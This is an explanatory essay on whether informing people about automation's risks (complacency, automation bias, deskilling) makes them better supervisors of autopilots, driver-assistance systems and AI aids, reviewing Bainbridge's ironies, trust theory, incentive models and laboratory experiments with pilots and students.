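# Does knowing the risks of automation make people better at supervising it?

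## What supervisors of automation do, and what they can know about its risks

Supervising automation means watching a system that does a task and stepping in when it errs. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise chemical plants, and doctors have begun to supervise software that reads scans. Researchers began studying the subject seriously in the late 1970s, when new automation reached the airline cockpit. They have repeatedly found that supervisors check the system too little, trust it too much and lose skills they will need when it fails. One easy remedy is to tell supervisors about these tendencies, but whether people who know about them supervise more safely than people who don't is a separate question.

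The most familiar supervisor of automation today is probably a driver. Partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the arrangement to the public as "You Drive, You Monitor". According to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, the driver must still handle many routine driving tasks, monitor the automation's performance and be ready to take over. Tesla sells one such system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and they remain responsible for the car the whole time.

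Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with the driver-assistance system on (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, and the car's data logs could still show that it was not. Even if it was, he may have believed that the car could manage alone, or he may have known that it could not and fallen asleep anyway. Information about the system's limits can correct a mistaken belief, but it is much less clear what it does for a drowsy driver who already knows those limits.

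### Over-reliance, deskilling and task allocation

Over-reliance is depending on automation more than its reliability warrants. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse" and said that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Researchers now call these consequences automation complacency and automation bias.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found broad agreement on three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than some optimal rate, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only where an operator has made an error. Merritt and colleagues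 object that this is somewhat circular, because complacency is supposed to explain the error but is then partly defined by it.

"Complacency" also has a narrower meaning in research than in everyday use. In the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A driver who answers messages while the car steers fits that description. A driver who gazes at an empty road until his mind wanders has a somewhat different problem, a failure of vigilance, and a sleeping driver has stopped monitoring altogether. Digital Trends, like most news coverage, uses "complacency" for any loss of alertness. The distinction matters in practice because advice to put the phone away does not address boredom.

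Automation bias is relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, uses the standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. In 1988, for example, an airline crew chatted before takeoff and forgot to set the wing flaps. The warning device was not working, and the aircraft stalled moments after leaving the ground, killing 14 people. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation even though correct information was available. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites evidence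 from radiology and pathology that wrong AI prompts can lead doctors to reverse correct diagnoses.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand after automation has taken it over. Vaishya and Vaish point to endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for precancerous growths. Their detection rates fell when they went back to working unaided after a period with AI assistance. The two surgeons are more worried about trainees, who may become good at verifying an answer without ever learning to produce one. Strictly speaking a trainee like that has lost nothing, but the patient is no better off for the distinction. (Their article is an editorial, which gathers other people's findings and adds no data of its own.)

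Task allocation is the division of work between person and machine. It becomes a risk when it leaves the person a duty that people do badly whatever their attitude, such as watching for rare failures.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms. She described a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, and a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to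 half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of an automated plant usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than average when he is likely to have less. When a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the operator must still decide which of them to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She also argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

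In a 2017 tribute that borrows the title of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016, and judged the issues in it still unresolved. Cars with partial automation support his judgment. Bainbridge had proposed using alarms to detect problems, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and then asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. Many of these cars now have a version of such alarms, with sensors that check whether the driver is looking at the road or holding the wheel, and reminders that sound when the driver is not. When IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, it found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

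If she is right that the problem lies in the job itself, informing supervisors may not fix it. An operator could understand and accept her whole argument and still be unable to stay alert while watching a screen where little happens.

### What there is to know

Airlines first tried to inform pilots by lengthening the manual. The operations manual for a Boeing 727 in 1970 had 342 pages, a typical one for a Boeing 757 in 1983 had 1,500, and the one for today's Airbus A320 has roughly 2,700. Nobody could expect pilots to remember all of that. Researchers and pilots then together identified three kinds of knowledge that a person in an automated cockpit needed: knowledge of the automation, of the human operator, and of how automation changes the task. A proposed minimum standard for training drivers of partially automated cars uses the same three categories.

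Knowledge about the automation covers what each function does, how to tell whether it is on, and what can stop it from working. Drivers should know which cameras and sensors a function depends on and how these can fail. For example, adaptive cruise control may rely on a single radar unit in the grille, which mud from a puddle can disable, and a mattress on the roof can block the camera used to keep the car in its lane. Drivers should also know that a software update can change how the car behaves, and that every function has situations it cannot handle, including some that the engineers who designed it don't know about. Teaching drivers when the system may fail is called limitation-focused training.

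One kind of knowledge concerns the human operator. Vigilance drops off within about 15 to 20 minutes because of fatigue and mind wandering. (Bainbridge's figure was half an hour, and neither figure is fixed.) People tend to overestimate how well they could take over in an emergency. When there is a warning system, even the best-trained people come to rely on it and look less at the scene outside.

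Knowledge about how automation changes the driver's task mostly concerns who is in charge. The car cannot drive itself for any length of time, and the driver will probably be held responsible for whatever happens. It also helps if drivers decide before getting into the car when they should and shouldn't use the automation. Responsibility-focused training teaches drivers that they must watch the road and remain in charge, without listing every limit of the system.

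Instruction about a car can easily blur knowledge of the equipment with knowledge of oneself, though a driver could score perfectly on one and fail the other. A driver who knows that mud can block a radar can check the sensor and wipe it before setting off, then forget about it until it might be dirty again. Knowing that one's own vigilance fades within 15 to 20 minutes is much harder to use. The driver has to believe that this applies to him and not only to drivers in general, and has to act on it when his attention is fading and his mind has probably wandered. If the knowledge helps at all, it may help mainly through decisions made earlier, such as planning a stop, steering by hand for a stretch, or leaving the system off late at night. Some drivers may instead switch the automation on because they feel drowsy, thinking that a machine steers better than a dozing person. They overlook that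 automation lowers their attention further, and teaching them more about radar would not correct that mistake.

### Being told, practising and meeting a failure

People can acquire this knowledge in different ways. Awareness instruction means telling people about a risk of automation without letting them experience it, for example in a leaflet, a lecture or a paragraph in the owner's manual. Practice is repeated work at the task, either supervising the system or doing the job by hand. Failure exposure is training in which people experience real or staged failures of the automation.

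Bainbridge argued that operators who learn theory without practical exercises will not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and will not remember much either. She favoured a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. These are remedies for deskilling, but practice at supervising a reliable system may wrongly teach operators that it needs little watching, because almost nothing goes wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that both experts and beginners show it.

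Exposing people to automation failures during training gives them experience that a warning doesn't, though perhaps only with the functions they see fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants encountered faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms were later less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others. They seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed. The sample was small, and because the comparison group had also been warned, the experiment shows what experience adds to a warning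 but not how much a warning helps compared with none.

The 2010 review concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' training did reduce one of the two types of error in automation bias, so their result is compatible with the review's conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### What a study can measure

How well teaching people about automation's risks works depends on how one defines success. Knowledge is the easiest outcome to measure, because researchers can give people a lesson and then a quiz. A good score shows that people took in the lesson, but it is the weakest evidence about safety because nothing competes for their attention during a quiz.

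In questionnaires about trust, people say how far they rely on a system or how closely they would watch it, and their answers may reflect good intentions more than habits. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions about attitudes to automation and put them to 475 people online. They then described situations with a heavy workload and asked how often each person would check the automated system. Answers to the questions about monitoring predicted the answers about the situations fairly well, with a correlation of 0.42 in absolute value. But both measures were self-reports, and Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that observing behaviour, for instance through eye tracking, would give stronger evidence.

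Monitoring itself is therefore a better outcome to measure, and researchers can record where people look and how often they check. In eye-tracking work that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But people can look at something without noticing it. When other experimenters moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where operators could hardly avoid seeing it, complacency persisted. Bainbridge had observed something similar in control rooms, where people required to keep a log could write down the numbers without taking them in.

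The errors people catch are stronger evidence still. The experimenter stages a failure and records whether the person detects it and how fast. Driving studies usually measure response speed by takeover time, the time from a hazard or takeover request to the driver's first effective control input. These experiments lack realism because a participant in a one-hour session with several staged failures has good reason to expect another, while a commuter on a routine drive does not. Measuring deskilling requires a separate test with the automation switched off. Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" assessments of this kind for surgical trainees.

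Accidents matter most, but they are the hardest outcome to learn from. They are rare and have several causes, and in a case like Fairfield, investigators may not know at first whether the automation was on. Equipment, rules and training also tend to change in the same years, so the claim that educating pilots lowered airline crash rates is hard to test.

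## Theories of why awareness should help, and why it may not

The best-known argument that awareness should help comes from research on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that a supervisor's beliefs about the automation shape how far he trusts it, his trust shapes what he intends to do, and his intention leads him to rely on the system or do the job himself. Awareness instruction is meant to change the beliefs. A driver who learns that his car may fail to detect a stationary vehicle should trust it less near one and watch more closely.

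The aim is well-calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do and may be higher or lower than the trust a person starts with. Overtrust leads people to rely on a system beyond its abilities, and distrust leads them to reject equipment that would have helped. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution and be specific. A driver whose trust has good resolution trusts a much better system much more. One whose trust is specific can rely on the lane-keeping but doubt the braking, or rely on both until the roadworks begin. Specific trust can still be badly calibrated, as it was for Bahner and colleagues' trainees, who became wary of the aid's alarms but not of its diagnoses. To help operators develop suitable trust, Lee and See recommend teaching them how reliable the automation is likely to be, how it works and what its designers meant it for.

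Some results suggest that awareness helps. Pilots who knew that predictions about aircraft were only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. Air traffic controllers trusted a decision aid more appropriately after training on how its reliability varied with the situation. People will also keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can work around it. Even false information can have an effect. People respond more slowly to an alarm that is often false, but in one experiment the slowdown disappeared when they heard a rumour that understated the false alarm rate.

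Lee and See acknowledge, however, that information alone does not ensure suitable trust, because people feel trust as well as reason about it, and in their model feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. A person who intends to take over from an automated system may also be too busy to do it. Trusting attitudes also do not reliably go with poor monitoring. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. A lesson that only made people more suspicious might therefore not make them more observant.

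### Attention fades whatever a person intends

Knowing that they should keep watching doesn't make people able to do it. The longer people watch for rare and unpredictable signals, the worse they become at detecting them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites repeated findings that this kind of watching is stressful and mentally demanding, though it may look restful.

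Part of the trouble is mind-wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, it took up between 24% and 60% of people's time. Automation seems to encourage it. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleague Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. When the automation was doing more and the pilots had no need to interact with it, their thoughts drifted to other things instead of planning the rest of the flight, which automation is supposed to free them to do.

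People whose minds are wandering also notice fewer of the cues that would bring their attention back. In one theory that Gouraud and colleagues describe, inattention weakens a person's understanding of the situation, and the less they understand it, the less it holds their attention. Someone in that state may know that minds wander but not notice that their own is wandering.

A person supervising automation may notice his mind wandering, and some wandering is deliberate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. One knew what she was doing and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when she was really busy she might not realise it was happening. A leaflet about the risks would not help either of them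 much, because the first already has the information and the second would need it at a moment when she isn't thinking about it.

Knowing the risks could still help, because supervisors can often decide in advance how much other work to take on. Parasuraman and his colleagues gave people a simulated flight task in which an automated system watched the engines and sometimes failed. Participants who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand missed many more failures than people who watched the engines without automation. Participants who only supervised the automation showed no such drop in detection. Lee and See cite another experiment in which people with nothing else to do caught almost all the failures. Competing work therefore accounts for much of the drop, at least in sessions of laboratory length. A driver who can't stay alert for three hours by effort alone can still put his phone in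 the boot before setting off.

### Exempting oneself

People can accept that a bias exists and recognise it in others, yet still think they are free of it. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. It is a particular problem for awareness instruction, because a driver can believe a lesson about inattentive drivers and still think it applies only to other people.

Overrating one's own attention and reactions has much the same effect. "We're terrible at paying attention — and we think we're awesome at it," Casner told the news site Axios (*Drivers don't understand their cars' automated technology*). He thinks drivers become dangerously disengaged partly because they misjudge how well they could take over again. A driver who is sure he would recover in time sees a failure of the automation as a small matter, even if he knows how often it fails. Teaching him the failure rate doesn't correct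 his overconfidence in himself.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and performance when they gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Many had made only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. The result shows that people can feel vigilant when they are not. It isn't direct evidence of the blind spot, because the study would have had to tell people about the tendency and then ask whether it applied to them.

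Overconfidence can also make people rely too little on automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated the precision of their own judgment than because they doubted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same overconfidence can make people too relaxed when they expect to be able to take over from a machine in time, and too dismissive of a machine that offers advice. Making people less confident in themselves might improve how they supervise a self-driving car, but it might also make them more inclined to accept all of an AI's recommendations.

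### Daily experience outweighs a warning

A warning usually comes once, and the system then works day after day. Suppose that a lesson persuades a driver that his car will make a serious mistake on one trip in 100. If that were true, he would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 trips without such a mistake. After 500 quiet trips he has good reason to think that the lesson exaggerated. But suppose the true figure is one trip in 10,000. Then about 95% of drivers will get through 500 trips without a serious mistake, and their experience will tell them almost nothing about how bad the rare one could be. (These figures are invented, and they assume that every trip carries the same risk.)

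Experience can also mislead people, because they miss faults in work they don't check. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor a trusted system less, miss some of its faults and so trust it more. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked the AI's work at first, found it good and decided to let it work on its own. Another became careful again when an AI cited an article that did not exist, which she said "snapped me out of it". It is unclear how long such renewed care lasts, but Lee and See report that trust falls after a temporary fault and then gradually recovers.

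People can become complacent even when they know their work is dangerous. In May 2015, a group of British track workers had a near miss with a train at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. Earlier that day they had walked back from their place of work without incident while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The safety consultancy Aerossurance retells the case in *Complacency*, which also presents the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's distinction between people who fail to perceive a risk and people who perceive it correctly but decide they can live with it. Information helps the first group but may do little for the second, and a run of good luck can lead people into either.

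Lee and See's account also suggests why warnings influence people less than experience does. Vivid, specific instances stir people's feelings more than percentages do, and feelings strongly influence trust. A film of one crash might therefore have more effect than a table of failure rates, although it might also frighten people out of using a system that would have helped them.

### When checking less is rational

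In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the assumption, which the argument so far has shared, that supervisors who check rarely are making a mistake. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Checking takes time and attention away from other duties, so a supervisor who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be checking the right amount. Moray called such monitoring "eutactic", meaning that it weighs the time and attention that checking takes against the probability of a failure. Even someone who monitors this way will miss some failures, so a miss does not prove complacency.

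As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort, a missed failure does harm equal to 500 units, and a check always finds a failure if there is one. A supervisor who believes that the system fails once in 1,000 operations expects a check to prevent 500 × 1/1,000, or 0.5 units of harm. That is less than the effort it takes, so he should not check. If he believes that the system fails once in 200 operations, he expects a check to prevent 2.5 units of harm, which makes it well worth the effort. The break-even point is a believed failure rate of 1 in 500.

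In this example, awareness helps if the supervisor believes the error rate is 1 in 1,000 when it is actually 1 in 200, because once he learns the true rate, he should start checking. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a check saves only 0.05 units, and knowing this is a reason to check less. So a finding that informed people checked less often would not by itself show that the information had done harm.

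A more reliable system can also be more efficient to supervise but less safe. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an article on the website Arbital, observes that a system that is 99.99% reliable can be worse than one that is 99% reliable if its users become complacent. In the invented example, safety falls even though nobody is careless. Over 10,000 operations, the 99% system fails 100 times, and the supervisor, who rightly checks every operation, catches all 100 failures at a cost of 10,000 units. The 99.99% system fails once, and the supervisor, who rightly never checks, misses that failure and loses 500 units, which leaves him far better off overall even though one more failure gets through.

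This reasoning does not excuse a driver who stops watching the road. If a missed failure does a million units of harm instead of 500, a check is worth making even when the system fails only once in 500,000 operations. Whether infrequent checking is rational therefore depends on the figures put on the harm of a missed failure and the effort of a check, and on what those figures include. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of a simulated flight task in which, unlike in the example above, the best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with consistently reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse.

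Effort can affect decisions about advice in the same way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's recommendation or make the effort to work out the answer alone. He accepts the recommendation unless his own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by at least the effort divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 20 units more than a wrong one and the effort is equivalent to losing 1 unit, he will accept advice that is up to five percentage points less reliable than his own judgment. He may do so even when he knows the advice is less reliable, because the improvement isn't worth the effort.

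The simple calculation leaves out the loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that can invest in its people's ability to find errors while an automatic checker also looks for them. The better the checker, the less that ability adds from day to day, so the organisation cuts back on practice and then on training. In a numerical illustration, a stronger checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it is interrupted, detection at first falls to 21.5%, compared with 75.0% when the weaker checker is interrupted. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any workplace, but they show how a series of sensible decisions not to practise can leave an organisation finding far fewer errors when its checker stops working.

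### When others bear the loss

The calculation changes again when someone other than the supervisor bears most of the harm. At Fairfield the people seriously injured were the officers in the parked patrol car. Suppose a supervisor would personally bear only 50 of the 500 units lost in a missed failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 200, a check now saves him 0.25 units on average and costs him 1. If he considers only his own losses, he will not check unless he thinks the system fails more than once in 50 operations. Telling him the true rate makes no difference, because he already knows it. Telling him who else could get hurt might lead him to check, if he cares about them, and so might making him liable.

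Employers have tried to solve this problem with money. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research appears in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, argue that the more reliable an AI system is, the more it can cost to motivate people to oversee it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this for workers whose pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result. That result is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker fails to notice. When the AI almost never errs, a worker who does nothing gets nearly the same pay as one who checks everything. In the invented example, at a failure rate of 1 in 200, a one-unit check would be worthwhile for the worker only if more than 200 units of his pay depended on a correct result. At 1 in 10,000, more than 10,000 units would have to depend on it. As errors become rarer still, the required amount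 grows without limit.

### Attention and the limits of instruction

Researchers had mostly treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of judgment. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, both result from characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation interacting over time. A supervisor's attitudes matter, but so do the other tasks competing for his attention and the system's behaviour.

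Under the model, commission errors look less like simple gullibility. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may have weighed it against the scan and chosen badly, or may have given the scan too little attention to notice the conflict. A warning about automation bias helps less in the second case, because the doctor doesn't see that there is a choice to make.

That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", though instruction could still reduce it. Experiments such as those by Linda Skitka and her colleagues and by Bahner's group can test how much it does so, and for which errors.

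Together, the theories suggest that awareness should change deliberate choices more than continuous watching. A driver deciding whether to switch the system on, or a doctor deciding whether to accept a recommendation, has an occasion to recall what they have learned and act on it. Someone forty minutes into an uneventful watch has no such occasion unless something creates one. The difference should be one of degree, because attention also affects whether a doctor notices a doubtful recommendation, and because a choice made beforehand, such as putting the phone away, can improve the watching that follows. The prediction would be wrong if informed people caught more failures late in a long, quiet session without having changed how they worked, or if they were no more selective than others about when to use the automation and when to follow its advice.

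## Laboratory experiments: being told about over-reliance and experiencing a failure

Laboratory experiments can test the prediction that awareness helps people make deliberate choices more than it helps them watch continuously, because researchers can count omission and commission errors separately. If the prediction is right, telling people about over-reliance should prevent more commission errors than omission errors, because only a commission error starts with an instruction on the screen.

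### Knowing that the aid can fail

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first describes an experiment on whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an aid that announced when a button needed pressing. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

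Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They checked too little even though they underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and their average estimate was about 81%.

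Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked without it. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). They may have felt that way beforehand, or they may have come to that view afterwards to explain their own behaviour.

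### Teaching people about the two errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then used the same simulation to test awareness instruction directly. They recruited 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions over four flights, and everyone knew that it was good but imperfect.

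The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told a second group that they must check every instruction. They told a third group the same thing as the second, but also taught them that people tend to rely too heavily on such aids. This group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, for instance by watching the gauges even when the aid was silent. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction the aid gave.

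Out of six possible commission errors, people told they could check made 3.84 on average, people told they must check made 3.31, and people taught about the errors made 2.59. The last group made about a third fewer errors than the first, but still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and neither the lesson, the order to check, the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member changed that number significantly.

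The benefit is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. The standard test divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, and the report gives the result as 12.80, which would leave almost no room for chance. But the means and standard deviations in the same report give about 3.8, if each instruction went to 32 crews or solo pilots. The threshold for significance is about 3.1, so the effect passes, but not by much. (The variation between groups alone comes to about 12.6, so the printed figure may be that number, entered by mistake in place of the ratio.)

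Skitka also reports that people who had the lesson made significantly fewer commission errors than people who had only been told that they must check. Judging by the published figures, however, that gap of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance. This comparison matters more than the others because it is the only one in the experiment that measures what knowing about automation bias added, since both groups had been told that they must check.

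With that reservation, the results match the prediction, since the lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It is harder to explain why the "Verify" prompt had no effect, since it appeared exactly when people had a choice to make. Perhaps people stop reading a word that appears with every message when most of the messages are correct. The lesson may have helped by giving people a reason to check, which a one-word reminder does not, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

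### Professional pilots

Unlike students, professional pilots have habits to unlearn, formed over years of using automation that nearly always works. A parallel study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), tested whether instruction would help them too. It gave professional crews explicit training about automation bias and display prompts to verify the automation's output. Neither had a detectable effect on commission or omission errors.

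The pilots may have already known most of what the training taught, or a short lesson may have had little effect after years of experience. The training may also have helped slightly, but too little for the study to detect. If the true benefit is as modest as it appeared to be among the students, a study would need many crews to find it. Still, the best evidence for awareness instruction comes from novices, and nobody has reproduced it with pilots, for whom the instruction was meant.

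In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tried to make some pilots feel responsible by holding them accountable for their performance. The pilots, all used to computerised cockpits, flew scenarios that offered opportunities for both kinds of error. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers analysed the data afterwards, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

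The correlation between feeling accountable and checking more is weak evidence that the feeling improves supervision, because the researchers had not assigned it to anyone. A conscientious pilot will probably both check more and feel more accountable, even if the feeling has no influence on the checking. The checking may also have come first, since a pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to describe himself as accountable. The pilots' accounts were also not wholly reliable, since some of them "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. When the researchers did control accountability, it made no difference, which suggests at least that telling pilots they will answer for their performance is not enough to produce the attitude that went with better checking.

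### Meeting a failure during training

Bahner and colleagues tested what experiencing failures adds to a warning about them. Their 24 engineering students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. On a second day they learned to use the automated aid and heard that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During this training the system developed ten faults. The aid raised the alarm every time for half the students but missed two faults for the rest. The experimenter then gave the second group feedback on which faults they had detected, so that none of them could overlook the aid's failures.

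All the students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The aid handled the next two faults correctly and missed the thirteenth, which 22.2% of the warning-only group and 18.2% of the other group failed to notice in time.

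The warned-only group probably improved because the tenth fault gave them the experience of failure that the others had gained in training, and one failure seems to have been enough. The training's advantage therefore applied only to the first missed alarm, but that is considerable in a real plant, where the first missed alarm may cause an accident. Even before anything went wrong, while the aid reported no fault, students who had experienced failures in training called up information about 19 times a minute, compared with about 14 times for the others.

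These percentages describe very few people. The 80% corresponds to eight people out of ten and the 18.2% to two out of eleven, after the researchers excluded one student for not following the procedure. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be much smaller.

The aid raised an alarm at the fourteenth fault but gave a false diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students accepted it and sent the wrong repair order, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a companion study in which trainees had experienced false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent.

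Each kind of failure made people more careful about the function that had failed but not about the other. Bahner and colleagues had predicted this, although Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Distrust may not have spread here partly because guarding against a missed alarm takes different work from guarding against a false diagnosis, so practice at one does not train the other. To catch missed alarms, an operator has to keep sampling readings while everything seems well, whereas checking a diagnosis means comparing a particular claim with the few readings that could disprove it.

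The students also had good reason to keep trusting the diagnoses, which had all been correct during training. Bahner and colleagues consider the ability to distinguish between functions desirable, and they recommend that training include failures of every function. That is sound advice for known failures, but trainers can't stage failures that nobody has thought of.

### How long the protection lasts

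Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation to study the combined effects of good and bad experiences with an aid. They warned all 88 engineering students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right five or 20 times in a row, depending on the group, before giving a false diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed that final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Experiencing a failure can therefore reduce commission errors, provided it is the kind of failure that leads to them, such as a false diagnosis.

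The early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check less as their trust returned, so a researcher who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail at the start looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the rest.

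Reichenbach and colleagues accordingly suggest that the effect on behaviour is more enduring than the effect on trust. The errors themselves give less support for this:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit came from students who encountered the second failure within about half an hour of the first. After two hours, the groups differed by one person. There were too few errors to tell whether the protection faded or lasted the two hours, and an operator may need it to last for years.

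### Checking without taking in

Some people accepted a false diagnosis even after making the necessary checks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also describes an experiment with 56 students, in which 18 of those who had an aid followed its first false diagnosis. Seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had called up every reading that contradicted the aid.

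Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who opened the contradictory readings but missed the error went through them at their usual pace. The students who missed it seem to have kept up the routine of checking after they had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed, much like Bainbridge's operators, who could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

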